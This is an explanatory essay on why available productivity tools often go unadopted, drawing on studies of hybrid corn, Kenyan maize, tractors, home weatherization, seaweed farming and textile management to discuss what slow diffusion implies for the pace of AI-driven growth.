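# Why available productivity tools often go unadopted, and what this implies for the speed of AI-driven growth

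## The puzzle of useful tools that spread slowly

American farmers could buy tractors from 1910, but very few did before 1920, and they were still replacing horses and mules with tractors in the 1950s. This delay long puzzled economists, as Stokey (2020) notes in *Technology Diffusion*. Other researchers have described slow uptake in medicine and manufacturing, often of things that plainly worked. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, observe that an invention often looks like a single event, while its spread looks continuous and rather slow. An invention raises output only once people use it, so the causes of delay affect how fast economies grow.

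### Terms

Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to start using a technology. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of possible users as more of them adopt it. Intensity of use is how much an adopter uses the technology. A farm with one tractor and twenty working horses has adopted the tractor but uses it at low intensity.

Some technologies matter more than others for growth. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is one that most industries can use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions.

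Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists can't observe it directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract what the growth of labour and capital accounts for, and attribute the rest to total factor productivity. If output grows 3% in a year, and extra workers and machines account for two percentage points of that, total factor productivity has grown by 1%. Stokey cautions that a remainder of this kind includes whatever the input figures omit, though a substantial part of it is surely technological change.

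### How long diffusion takes

Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) provides the classic measurements. It followed twelve important innovations through four American industries: coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. According to Stokey, it took between 0.9 and 15 years for half of the firms to adopt an innovation, with an average of 7.8, and the whole process often took 20 years or more. The steel innovations included by-product coke ovens, which capture the gas and tar released when coal turns into coke, and continuous annealing lines, which heat-treat steel as it runs through. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues note in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017) that every major iron and steel firm eventually adopted these two, but more than ten years passed before half of them had.

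Adoption across a whole industry was probably even slower, because Mansfield followed only the larger firms, which tend to adopt sooner than small ones, and only innovations that ended in full adoption. The range from 0.9 to 15 years also needs explaining, since some of Mansfield's twelve innovations spread quickly. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whom Atkin and colleagues quote, noted both the slowness of diffusion and "the wide variations in the rates of acceptance".

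The delays are much longer for whole countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer technologies sooner than old ones. These lags are estimated from how use of each technology grew, because most countries have no record of when the first telephone or steamship arrived. Use grows fastest, in percentage terms, just after a technology arrives and then settles to a steadier pace, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently.

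In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) applied a fuller version of the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated two measures that a single adoption figure combines. The first is the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, which averaged 42 years, ranging from 130 for mechanised spindles to 6 for the internet. Lags have shrunk over time, and faster in poor countries. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was about 1.1% shorter outside the West and about 0.8% shorter within it.

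Countries also differ in how intensively they use technologies, and this gap has widened. Non-Western countries used the average technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. Their relative intensity falls by about 0.5% for each later year of invention, or roughly 40% over a century. When Comin and Mestieri put the trends in adoption lags and intensity into a growth model, it reproduced about three quarters of the widening in the income gap between the West and the rest from 1820 to 2000. In the model, differences in lags accounted for most of the widening in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity for most of it in the twentieth.

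So arrival has become less of an obstacle, and the larger question is why people who have a technology use so little of it. Comin and Mestieri do not try to answer that question. Their measure of intensity combines into one figure everything specific to a technology in a given country, such as a tax, a lack of roads for trucks or a shortage of credit. They could estimate plausible and precise lags for only 65% of their country-technology pairs.

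*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the exercise to 31 technologies and finds a similar average lag of 41 years, but a lag of only 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. It also reports that the intensity gap has closed for mobile networks, with developing economies at 135% of the advanced-economy level for 4G. However, the mobile data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, which makes this weaker evidence that use has caught up. For the internet, the same estimates put developing economies at about 44% of the advanced-economy level.

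### The S-shaped curve

If one plots the share of firms or farms that have adopted a technology against time, the result usually looks like a stretched letter S: a slow start, a steep middle and a long flattening. The standard equation for it is the logistic,

dF/dt = bF(1 − F)

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, t is time in years and b sets the pace. The usual reading is contagion. Non-users copy users, so the number of new adopters depends on how often the two meet, which is proportional to F(1 − F). Early on there are few users to copy, and late on there are few people left to do the copying. Growth peaks when F is one half, at b/4 a year. With b at 0.3 that is 7.5 percentage points a year.

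Dividing both sides by F(1 − F) and integrating gives

ln[F/(1 − F)] = a + bt

where a is a constant that places the curve in time. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of having adopted, and it rises by b every year. At 10% adoption it equals ln(1/9), or −2.197; at 90% it equals ln 9, or +2.197. The distance is 4.39, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/b years. With b at 0.3 this is 14.6 years, or about 15. The stretch from 1% to 10% takes another 2.4/b years, which is eight years in this example, and anyone watching the industry during those years would see very little happen.

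*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) fitted this curve to 1,750 national records covering 112 technologies. The median b was 0.16, which means going from 10% to 90% takes 27.5 years. The median time fell from 44 years for the earliest technology in the data (1743) to 7.2 years for the latest (2011). Small, cheap and standardised technologies spread faster. But no combination of technology and country characteristics tested explained more than 32% of the variation in speed, and for technologies that mainly firms adopt, unit size, material use and lifetime had no association with speed.

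Mansfield had more success with a narrower sample. In his equation, as Stokey sets it out, b equals a constant for the industry, plus 0.53 times the profitability of the innovation, minus a term for its cost relative to the firm's assets. Profitability here is the payback period that firms in the industry normally require, divided by the payback period of the innovation. With an industry constant of −0.57 and no cost term, an innovation that pays back one and a half times as fast as firms require has a b of about 0.23 and takes some 20 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. One that pays back twice as fast as required has a b of 0.49 and takes nine years. The equation fit the data almost perfectly, but a close fit was likely with six coefficients and only twelve innovations.

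The statistical fit is clearer than the reason for it. Firms may have adopted profitable innovations faster because more of them stood to gain, or because news of a large gain travels further and is easier to believe.

The curve alone cannot show why a technology spreads as it does. Suppose every firm knows all about a new machine from the start. Firms differ in how much they would gain from it, with most near the middle and a few at the extremes, and the machine's price falls steadily. The share of firms for which it is worth buying will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, producing an S-shaped curve even though no firm has learned from another. Economists call this a rank model, and they call the contagion explanation an epidemic model. Fink and colleagues list other possible explanations, including models in which the benefit shrinks as competitors adopt and models in which firms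 race to adopt early.

Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, treats S-curves as empirical regularities and warns against reading them as causal mechanisms or universal laws. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) document this regularity in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They collected 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that after rescaling they follow nearly the same path, somewhat lopsided compared with the logistic. The fuller version, Wagenvoort's *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), cautions that the sample includes only technologies that reached at least 80% of their eventual level, so it leaves out failures and recent technologies that spread slowly. Leaving out the slow recent technologies could make diffusion seem to have sped up more than it has, and a similar concern applies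 to the acceleration that Greene and colleagues report.

The S-shape also depends on what is measured. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow a logistic path when the measure includes intensity of use. Measures such as kilowatt-hours per person lack the 100% ceiling that limits the share of adopters.

### What "unadopted" can mean

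Sometimes the tool is simply not there to adopt. Breeders had to develop hybrid corn separately for each growing region, and, as Stokey retells Zvi Griliches's 1957 study, it reached a tenth of the corn acreage in parts of Iowa by 1935 and in parts of Alabama only by 1949. Much of Alabama's delay lay with the seed companies, which went first to the larger and more profitable markets. Setting such cases aside, a firm that gets nothing from an available tool can be in any of four positions:

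- The tool is unknown to it.
- It knows the tool, has weighed it up and has rejected it.
- It has the tool and leaves it unused, as most of the football makers in Pakistan did with a cutting die that Atkin and colleagues gave them.
- It uses the tool badly, like an office that adds up figures on a calculator and types the total into a spreadsheet.

Most statistics don't separate these cases. In a survey of whether firms have a technology, those that don't know about it and those that doubt its value both answer "no", while those that leave it idle and those that misuse it both answer "yes". Mansfield's counts of adopting firms have this limit. Measures of intensity do better, but many of them count equipment, including computers that nobody switches on.

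The right remedy depends on why a firm isn't using a tool. Advertising may reach a firm that has never heard of the tool, but it is wasted on one that has weighed the costs and benefits and declined. A subsidy for buying machines does nothing for a firm that already owns one and leaves it idle. Jibril and Roper (2025), in *Factors influencing firms' adoption of advanced technologies*, a review for the British government, point out that after adopting a tool, a firm must still absorb it and make it routine. What helps with one step can hinder the other. For example, they cite evidence that too much competition makes it harder for firms to turn an adopted technology into routine.

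### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

Researchers have offered five main reasons why firms leave useful tools unadopted, and each should leave a different trace.

- The tool does not pay for the firms that lack it. If so, they will take it up when wages, prices or the size of their market change, without any new information, and a firm that received it free would gain little.
- Firms cannot tell which tool would help them. In that case a credible demonstration or an outside diagnosis will change what they do while every price stays the same.
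- People inside the firm lose by it. Economists speak of misaligned incentives when a change that benefits the firm costs the people who must carry it out or report on it. A payment to those people, too small to alter the firm's own calculation, should then bring adoption.
- The firm lacks the staff. Firms alike in size, trade and location will then differ in adoption according to whom they employ, and a new hire with the right skills will achieve what a discount did not.
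- The gains wait for reorganisation. Firms that already have the tool will then show little gain, or even a loss, until they have made the complementary investment, meaning the training, redesign of work, data and equipment that a technology needs before it pays, as factories had to when they replaced steam engines with electric motors.

In practice, these explanations are hard to tell apart. Atkin and colleagues note that researchers can rarely observe directly which technologies a firm uses, and even more rarely what those technologies cost and yield or what the firm knows about them. The explanations also overlap. A firm without an engineer will struggle to judge engineering tools, so a shortage of staff can look like a shortage of information. The five explanations don't cover everything, either. Jibril and Roper sort the barriers into eleven groups, some of which, such as regulation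 and relations with suppliers, lie largely outside the firm. Weak competition, which other economists stress, plays a slightly different role because it helps explain how a firm can leave a good tool unused and stay in business.

The explanations imply different speeds for AI adoption, so they bear on whether AI will bring gradual growth (raising the yearly growth rate by a few percentage points at most, over decades) or abrupt growth (raising it several-fold within a few years). If AI tools are not yet profitable for most firms, use could jump as soon as they become cheap or capable enough, and the long lags of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to when that happens. If firms cannot tell which tools help, the pace depends on how quickly trustworthy results circulate, which may be slowly when the tools change faster than anyone can test them. Misaligned incentives last until firms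 change how they pay and reassure their staff, which might take one round of contracts or a long fight. A shortage of skilled staff lasts as long as it takes to train them, unless AI can do the missing specialists' work. If the gains depend on reorganisation, most existing firms would need years to rebuild even with very capable software, and the fastest gains might come from new firms with nothing to rebuild.

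## The view that non-adopters are mostly right

The simplest explanation is that people who don't adopt a tool usually have good reason not to. A tool that is profitable on average may not be profitable for them, its price may be a small part of the total cost of using it, and even someone who would profit by buying today may profit more by waiting a year. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be ignorant, lazy or in conflict with their employer. If it is right, non-adoption puzzles outsiders only because they consider just the average gain and the purchase price.

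### Hybrid corn in America

Hybrid corn is the standard example. Breeders produce it by crossing inbred lines, and it yields roughly 15 to 20% more than the open-pollinated corn that American farmers grew before the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts, allowing each curve to level off below 100%. He then had to explain when hybrids arrived in each area, how fast farmers adopted them, and at what percentage adoption leveled off.

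Seed companies tended to bring hybrid corn to large markets first. Griliches's later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), reports a rank correlation of 0.7 between an area's density of corn and its date of entry, or 0.9 without the Southeast.

How fast farmers then switched depended on what they stood to gain. The seed cost about the same everywhere and raised yields by about the same percentage, so farmers with good land gained more per acre. A 20% increase adds ten bushels an acre to a yield of 50, but only four to a yield of 20. Farmers with more acres in corn also gained more in total. Acreage and the gain per acre together accounted for between 57 and 69% of the variation in speed, depending on the equation. Iowa, in the heart of the Corn Belt, went from 10 to 90% adoption in four years. Griliches also added an index of farmers' living standards, which made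 no clear difference.

The ceilings on adoption are the best evidence that non-adopters were right. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60% of the acreage. Yields there were low and unreliable, and the seed paid only on better or irrigated land. In some marginal areas, a farmer grew corn just for the family, a cow and a few chickens, with no nearby market for a surplus. A higher yield would have freed some land, but the land might have had no other use, so these farmers had little reason to buy hybrid seed.

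The evidence on how quickly farmers adopted hybrid corn is harder to interpret. Griliches cites estimates from Kansas that extra spending on hybrid seed returned 300 to 1,000%. Farmers who knew that would have switched in a single season, but almost all tried hybrids on a small area first and watched the results. Griliches thought that large gains speed up adoption partly because people notice them sooner, so some of the effect he found for profit is an effect of learning.

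His data were also poor. Three separate sets of figures on how far hybrids outyielded the old corn showed no relationship to each other, which he called very discouraging. He relied instead on each area's yields before hybrids arrived, but good corn land in America tended to belong to better-off people. He therefore could not fully separate the effect of low yields from the effect of farmers' poverty, though the western plains helped, because farmers there were slow to adopt without being poor.

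### Hybrid maize in Kenya

Kenya looked like a counterexample because many farm households did without hybrid maize, even though hybrid maize and fertiliser had raised yields and profits by 40 to 100% in trials at the country's experiment stations. Both had been on sale since the 1960s, and about 90% of farm households had used hybrid seed at some point. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2009, published in *Econometrica* in 2011), Suri followed just over 1,200 households from 1997 to 2004. Total use of hybrid seed barely changed, but about 30% of the households started or stopped using it.

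The difficulty is to work out what hybrid seed would have done for the farmers who did not plant it. Households with hybrid seed had yields 54 to 100% higher than the others, but they may simply have been better farmers. Comparing each household with itself over time brings the gain down to about 9%, which assumes that everyone gains equally. Suri let the gain differ from farm to farm. Leaving out weather and other inputs, her equation is

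y = τ + θ + (β + φθ)h

where y is the logarithm of a household's yield in a given year, and h is 1 if it planted hybrid seed that year and 0 if not. The term τ is general farming ability, which helps equally with either seed. β is the average gain from hybrid seed. The term θ is the part of a farm's productivity that bears on the choice between seeds, and φ links it to the gain. If φ is negative, farms that do badly with ordinary seed gain most from the hybrid. Suri inferred θ from each household's planting history: whether it used hybrid seed in both years, in neither, or in only one.

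She found a negative φ and an average gain of about 60%. Households that switched to or from hybrid seed gained almost nothing from it, which would explain why they switched so easily. Those that always planted it gained a good deal. Surprisingly, she estimated that the households that never planted it, about a fifth of the sample, would have gained about 150%.

According to Suri, these households would have had to travel a long way to get the seed. They lived further from fertiliser sellers, motor roads and public transport. Seed sold at the same price across the country, so dealers could not charge more in remote districts to cover the cost of operating there, and few had reason to open shops. Her figure of 150% is a gross return, which leaves out the cost of reaching the seller. After subtracting that cost, she argues, the return was low and the farmers were right to decline. The country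 could still be losing maize, since nearer shops would make the seed worth buying, but Suri had no figures for what it would cost to bring them closer.

She also did not measure the net return directly. She showed that the farmers with the highest estimated gains lived furthest away, and inferred that distance cancelled out the gain. The results hold mainly when she leaves out two of the 22 districts, where many adults died between the surveys.

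The 150% estimate also has a more technical problem. Suzuki (2024), in *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption*, points out that Suri's method assumes general ability, τ, has no influence on who adopts. That assumption fails if hybrid farming costs more than ordinary farming, because an able farmer gets more maize from the same percentage gain and so covers the extra cost more easily. In 1,000 simulations of such farmers, the method gave the wrong return for those who never adopted and those who always did, but the right one for those who switched, because the data include their harvests with each kind of seed. The near-zero gain for switchers is therefore the sounder finding, and it also best supports the view that farmers choose sensibly.

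Whether adoption has stalled may depend partly on which years one looks at. *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* reports survey data in which both adoption and yields rose. *Agricultural Technology in Africa* (Suri and Udry, 2022) concludes that returns across the continent differ widely from farm to farm and that no single constraint explains why adoption has stagnated.

### Tractors and the price of labour

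A tool that is a poor choice for nearly everyone at first can also become a good choice for nearly everyone later, even if nobody learns anything new about it. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, make this argument about the American tractor between 1910 and 1960. They used a standard growth model without frictions, in which farmers know what tractors can do and choose whatever is most profitable at current prices. They found that farmers in the model switched to tractors as slowly as real farmers did.

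The main reason was wages. Horses need much more labour than a tractor, so they can be the cheaper choice when wages are low. Suppose, hypothetically, that a team costs $100 a year to feed, a tractor costs $250 a year to own and run, and the horses take 500 more hours of work a year. At 20 cents an hour, the horses cost $200 including the extra labour, and the farmer keeps them. At 40 cents, they cost $300, so the farmer switches to the tractor without having learned anything new about it.

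Tractors also improved. Until the early 1930s almost all American models had wheels at a fixed spacing, and many farms could not give up their horses until more versatile machines arrived. An earlier version of *Frictionless technology diffusion* includes the prices of horses and mules among the forces driving adoption, since a tractor has to compete with a team at its current price.

If non-adopters are right, their choices should change when wages do, as farmers' choices do in Manuelli and Seshadri's model. But a model with slow learning might fit the national tractor adoption curve equally well. Only a comparison of farms could show whether horses were still the more economical choice for the farmers who kept them in 1935.

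### Savings that existed on paper

In the cases so far, researchers had to estimate the gain from people's choices, but an experiment can measure it. Engineers have long calculated that insulation and similar home improvements pay for themselves, but many households don't make them. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested these calculations on the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home energy programme in the United States, which makes such improvements free for low-income households.

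Because the researchers could not make anyone accept the work, they chose households at random from a sample of more than 30,000, encouraged them to apply, and compared their energy use with that of the rest. Dividing the difference in energy use by the difference in take-up gives the average saving in homes that accepted the work because of the encouragement. For instance, if encouragement raises take-up by five percentage points and average energy use falls by 0.5%, those homes must have cut their use by an average of 10%.

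The work did reduce energy use, but for every $100 the programme spent, households saved only about $50 on energy. The engineers' model had projected about $125, or 2.5 times the real savings. Fowlie and colleagues put the average return at about −9.5% a year, even counting the wider benefits to society. Indoor temperatures were not significantly higher in the treated homes, so families turning up the heating probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

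Anyone who had declined to pay for this work would have been right, and the engineers wrong. But the households in the study were offered it for free, and most of those the researchers encouraged to take part still did not. A bad return on $100 cannot explain why someone would turn down $50 of savings that cost them nothing. The effort and disruption might, since the household has to apply and then have workers in the house, but distrust of a free offer or inertia would lead to the same refusals.

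### When it pays to wait

Some people who have not adopted a tool intend to, but are waiting for a better time. Suppose a tool costs 100 now and 80 next year, and saves its owner 15 a year. If the owner needs it for ten years, it saves 150, so buying now is profitable. But waiting a year is more profitable by 5, because the buyer pays 20 less for the tool and gives up only 15 in savings.

If the price goes on falling by a fifth each year, it pays to wait longer still:

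| When the firm buys | Price | Savings up to year ten | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| After one year | 80 | 135 | 55 |
| After two years | 64 | 120 | 56 |
| After three years | 51 | 105 | 54 |

The firm should wait as long as the price will fall over the coming year by more than the tool would save in that year. Here it should buy after two years, when the next price cut is only 13. Interest slightly strengthens the case for waiting, because the firm can earn a return on the money in the meantime. A quality improvement works like a price cut if early buyers cannot upgrade. Faster progress can therefore slow adoption for a while, and a survey taken in the first two years would find no users of a tool that pays for itself.

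Waiting also has value when nobody yet knows whether the tool works. Suppose the price stays at 100, but the tool will save either 30 a year or nothing, with equal chances. Buying now still gains 50 on average (half of 300, less 100). But suppose the firm will find out next year whether the tool works, perhaps from a neighbour that has bought one. If it waits, it will buy only if the tool works, so it gains either 170 (nine years of savings less the price) or nothing, an average of 85. That is 35 more than it would gain by buying now, a difference economists call the option value of waiting. This value exists because the firm cannot get its 100 back once it has bought.

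However, if every firm waits for its neighbour to go first, none of them will have learned anything about the tool by next year. Corn farmers avoided this problem by trying the seed on a small area, but a tractor is harder to try on a small scale.

Some evidence suggests that buyers do think this way. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found support for Nathan Rosenberg's argument that people give heavy weight to expected improvements when deciding whether to buy. But waiting makes sense only while a better product is on the way. The most common hybrid maize in Kenya in 2004 dated from 1986, so a farmer who had held out for a better one would have waited eighteen years.

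### Refusals that are harder to defend

Fertiliser in western Kenya is a harder case for the view that non-adopters are mostly right. In trials there by Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson, fertilising the growing maize returned between 100 and 162% on average, according to Suri, yet many farmers bought none. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson 2009) traces this to procrastination. Farmers have money after the harvest and mean to buy fertiliser for the next season, but getting it takes a little trouble, so they put it off and have spent the money by the time they need the fertiliser. Economists call this present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to today's effort and pleasures. Some people also fail to foresee that they will do the same tomorrow.

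The three tested the idea by briefly offering farmers free delivery of fertiliser just after the harvest. More of them bought it, and by Suri's account the effect was about as large as that of a 50% subsidy. Discounts later in the season had a smaller effect. When farmers could choose between price schedules, many chose one that pushed them to buy early, which makes little sense for someone who expects to keep the money until it is needed. J-PAL's *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in such trials, notes that farmers in the scheme did not keep using more fertiliser in later seasons, as they would have if it had taught them that fertiliser pays.

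Some of the farmers who bought no fertiliser may have been right, because returns differ here too. In other trials by the same three economists, Suri notes, fertiliser returned about 70% a year on average but nothing when farmers combined it with hybrid seed. This does not explain why the date of a delivery offer mattered so much to the rest. A weaker defence is that someone with no safe place to keep cash might sensibly welcome a chance to turn it into fertiliser, which relatives are less likely to ask for. But that farmer could have bought fertiliser after the harvest anyway by making a trip to the shop.

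These results also make Suri's own evidence harder to interpret. Non-adopters live far from the shops, but if a small errand can deter farmers from a purchase that would double their money, distance may have simply deterred them rather than made the purchase unprofitable.

Griliches predicted that when farmers seemed to be passing up a profit, a closer look would show that "the change was not as profitable as it appeared to be". He turned out to be right about home insulation. But this explanation needs evidence in each case, because any refusal to adopt can be attributed to an unmeasured cost. It is least convincing when firms turned down a measured gain at almost no cost. Pakistani football makers, for example, were given a better cutting die for free and left it unused. Indian textile firms went without simple management routines until an experiment introduced them for free and showed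 that they were profitable.

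## The view that firms cannot tell which tool would help them

A manager must choose a tool without the results economists have after an experiment. The list of candidates is long, most are useless to the firm, and each has a seller who praises it. A weaving mill might buy faster looms, stock-control software, a maintenance contract or a training course. The manager must also know what is wrong with the mill. One who blames slow looms will not look into stock control, even if spoiled yarn costs the mill far more.

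This explanation treats non-adopters as sensible people who lack a particular piece of knowledge.

### The cost of finding out

Suppose a firm is considering 40 tools. Each has a 5% chance of suiting the firm and saving it $200,000 in total, after covering the tool's own cost. Otherwise it saves nothing. The firm can find out which tools suit it only by testing them, which takes up staff time, disrupts production and costs $15,000 a tool. The expected gain from a test is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, which is less than the test costs. The firm therefore tests none of the 40, although on average two of them would have saved it money.

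The firm has made no mistake, given what it knows, because testing the whole list would cost $600,000 and uncover only about $400,000 of savings. But an outsider who later learned which two tools worked would see that the firm had passed up $400,000, and might well blame its managers.

If a test costs $5,000 instead, the firm should test all 40, spending $200,000 to gain $400,000 on average. Adoption jumps from no tools to about two, though the tools and their prices have not changed. The jump is sudden because all the candidates look equally promising. If some looked better than others, the firm would test those first, and adoption would rise more gradually as tests became cheaper.

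A test is worth running when

pV > c

where p is the chance that the tool suits the firm, V is what it would then save and c is the cost of the test. With c at $15,000, p has to exceed 7.5%. Cheaper evaluation lowers c, while good advice raises p. Suppose an adviser can cut the list to ten tools without losing the useful ones. Each of the ten then has a 20% chance, and testing them all brings a net gain of $250,000 on average.

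But the firm has to know that the adviser is good. A bad adviser who picks ten tools at random leaves the chance at 5%. A firm that can't tell good advisers from bad ones has to treat each as average, and if fewer than one in six is good, testing the first tool on an adviser's list costs more than it is expected to return.

Seeing that rivals still use a tool also raises p, the chance that it works. Suppose similar firms have tried 1,000 tools, of which 50 worked. They still use 40 of the tools that worked and, perhaps out of habit or embarrassment, 95 of the 950 that didn't. A tool that a rival still uses has a 40 in 135 chance of working, or about 30%, so it is well worth a $15,000 test.

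However, somebody has to run the test first. Ten identical firms would together gain $100,000 on average from a $15,000 test, but none of them would run it alone. Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, cite this problem as the main economic reason for governments to pay for such information.

### Problems that nobody has noticed

The example starts with a list of tools, so it assumes the manager is already looking for one. *Business Basics* (Wu and Broughton 2019), a quick review of the evidence for the British government, divides adoption into four steps: recognising a need, identifying the options, deciding on one and acting. Managers who overrate their firm may never take the first step. Such misjudgements seem to be common. According to PEDL (2017), a research programme on private enterprise in low-income countries, managers often do not know how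 well their firm is managed, what good management consists of, or both.

Long experience does not necessarily teach producers what works best. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, surveyed 489 seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, who had been growing seaweed for 18 years on average. The farmers cut seaweed into pieces called pods, fix them to lines in the water and harvest about five weeks later. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size.

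The researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 of these farmers. In one version, the farmer cut pods as usual and field staff sorted them into small, medium and large before planting, so the trial compared only sizes the farmer already used. In the other, staff planted a wider range of weights. The best size differed from farmer to farmer. Switching from a farmer's usual average size to the best one would raise the median farmer's income by an estimated 7% in the first version and 38% in the second. Farmers had done better with the distance between pods, which they did notice. The usual 15 centimetres beat 20 for 80% of the farmers who tested spacing.

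The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting in these trials, yet they did not noticeably change their methods afterwards. Staff then gave each farmer a table of results from their own plot, showing which pod size had earned the most, and talked it through with them. After that, the share who reported changing a method rose by 16 percentage points relative to farmers outside the trials. The average weight of their pods also rose by about 7 grams relative to that comparison group, whose pods averaged 95 grams.

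Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which noticing things takes effort. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 1% chance that pod size matters, in which case getting it right would bring in $1,000 over the years. The expected gain is $10, so the farmer ignores pod size if tracking it takes $20 worth of effort. The farmer then cuts pods of all sizes without remembering their sizes, so if size does matter, the farmer can't learn this from the harvests and misses the $1,000 gain.

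The farmer's calculation resembles that of the firm with 40 tools, but the remedy is different. The firm needs new data that only a test can supply, while the farmer already produces useful data every season and needs someone to point out what they show. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the owners of Indian textile mills could likewise have learned the value of an uncluttered factory floor from ordinary variation in their own production. Their model also predicts that people will go wrong mainly in the parts of their work they cannot describe, which is simple to check.

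The results are limited because nobody measured the farmers' incomes afterwards, and the predicted gains assume that seaweed prices would hold and that farmers would change nothing else. The 7-gram change is small and only marginally significant, though the difference between how farmers responded to the trial and to the table is much clearer. The findings may also apply less to large firms, where a specialist has less to keep track of than a farmer working alone.

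### When someone else finds the answer

If ignorance holds firms back, they should adopt good practices once an outsider points them out. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) by giving free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms near Mumbai. The consultants spent a month in each of 20 plants, checking which of 38 routine practices it followed and recommending improvements. The practices included recording defects and their causes, servicing looms before they broke down, and keeping the yarn store in order. The consultants then stayed in 14 of the plants for four more months to help carry out the recommendations, while the other six served as the comparison group.

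Plants that got the extra help increased the share of the listed practices they used by about 38 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for the comparison plants. Productivity in the helped plants rose by 17% in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years their owners had opened more plants.

The consultants also recorded why firms had not adopted each practice. Many owners had never heard of the rarer ones, such as daily meetings to review the plant's figures. They knew about common ones, such as recording defects, but thought they would not be profitable, often because the firm was making money and its quality seemed no worse than its neighbours'. Bloom and colleagues concluded that lack of information was the main reason for non-adoption, and that weak competition had let badly managed firms survive.

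The comparison plants make this conclusion less secure. They also had a month of diagnosis, so they knew what the consultants recommended, but they acted on far less of it. The other plants then had four months of working alongside an expert, which may have convinced their owners of things that a list of recommendations would not have. This help also provided additional labor, so the experiment cannot separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of people to do the work. The sample was small, and the owners' reasons were reported by consultants, who sell knowledge and may therefore be inclined to see a need for it.

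For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still well ahead of the comparison group. Two of the reasons the firms cited most were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Neither implies that the practices were unprofitable, which would have supported the view that non-adopters are mostly right. Whatever the reason, ignorance does not easily explain why a firm would give up a practice it has already used.

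American factories also turned down about half of the free advice they received. Since 1976 the US Department of Energy has paid teams of engineering students and professors to inspect small and medium-sized plants and recommend ways to save energy. Anderson and Newell studied 38,920 of these recommendations, made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The average project would cost $7,400 and save an estimated $5,600 a year, but the plants adopted 53% of the recommendations.

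The researchers estimated each plant's cut-off as the midpoint between the longest payback period it had accepted and the shortest it had refused. The median cut-off was 1.2 years and the mean 1.4. For equipment that lasts ten years, a cut-off of 1.4 years means requiring a return of about 70% a year. Most of these plants would have turned down a $10,000 project that saves $5,000 a year for ten years, a return of about 49% a year.

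The projects that plants adopted are some evidence for the information view. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of them the plants would have carried out anyway, though comments in the records suggest that few were already about to start. Some plant managers learned nothing new from the audit, but it helped them persuade their superiors that an investment they already had in mind would pay off.

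The refusals are harder to explain by a lack of information. The managers had the project and its figures in front of them, so Anderson and Newell consider it unlikely that they refused because they lacked the kind of information an audit provides. Even when projects paid back almost at once, managers adopted only about 70% of them.

A manager can know about a project, though, and still not know whether to believe the estimated savings. Anderson and Newell cite earlier utility programmes that achieved only 50 to 80% of their predicted savings, and the home insulation that Fowlie and colleagues studied achieved an even smaller share. If a plant manager expects half the predicted savings, a payback of 1.4 years becomes 2.8 years, and the annual return on a ten-year project falls from about 70% to about 34%. That is still far above the interest rate on most loans, so distrust probably explains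 only some of the refusals.

The reasons managers gave don't settle why they turned projects down. The most common, at 27%, was that they were still considering the project. Others said that the initial cost was too high, that the plant lacked staff, or that the equipment might cause problems. Anderson and Newell found that up to 93% of the refusals could have had economic causes and up to 82% institutional ones, such as bureaucracy. These figures overlap because most of the answers fit both categories.

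### Learning what competitors do

Firms often don't know what their competitors are doing, even though watching them should be cheaper than testing a tool or hiring an adviser. For *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey to ask roughly 3,000 firms what share of similar firms used robots and what share used AI. According to *What Sparks Tech Adoption?*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the experiment, 93% guessed too low for at least one technology. The guesses fell short by about 25 percentage points on average.

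The researchers gave a random half of the firms the correct figures. Of these firms, 44.3% then said they planned to use robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others. The gap was about 11 points among firms that had most underestimated their competitors' adoption, while firms whose guesses had been nearly right barely reacted. Raising a firm's estimate of its competitors' adoption by one percentage point raised its own planned adoption of robots by 0.7 points.

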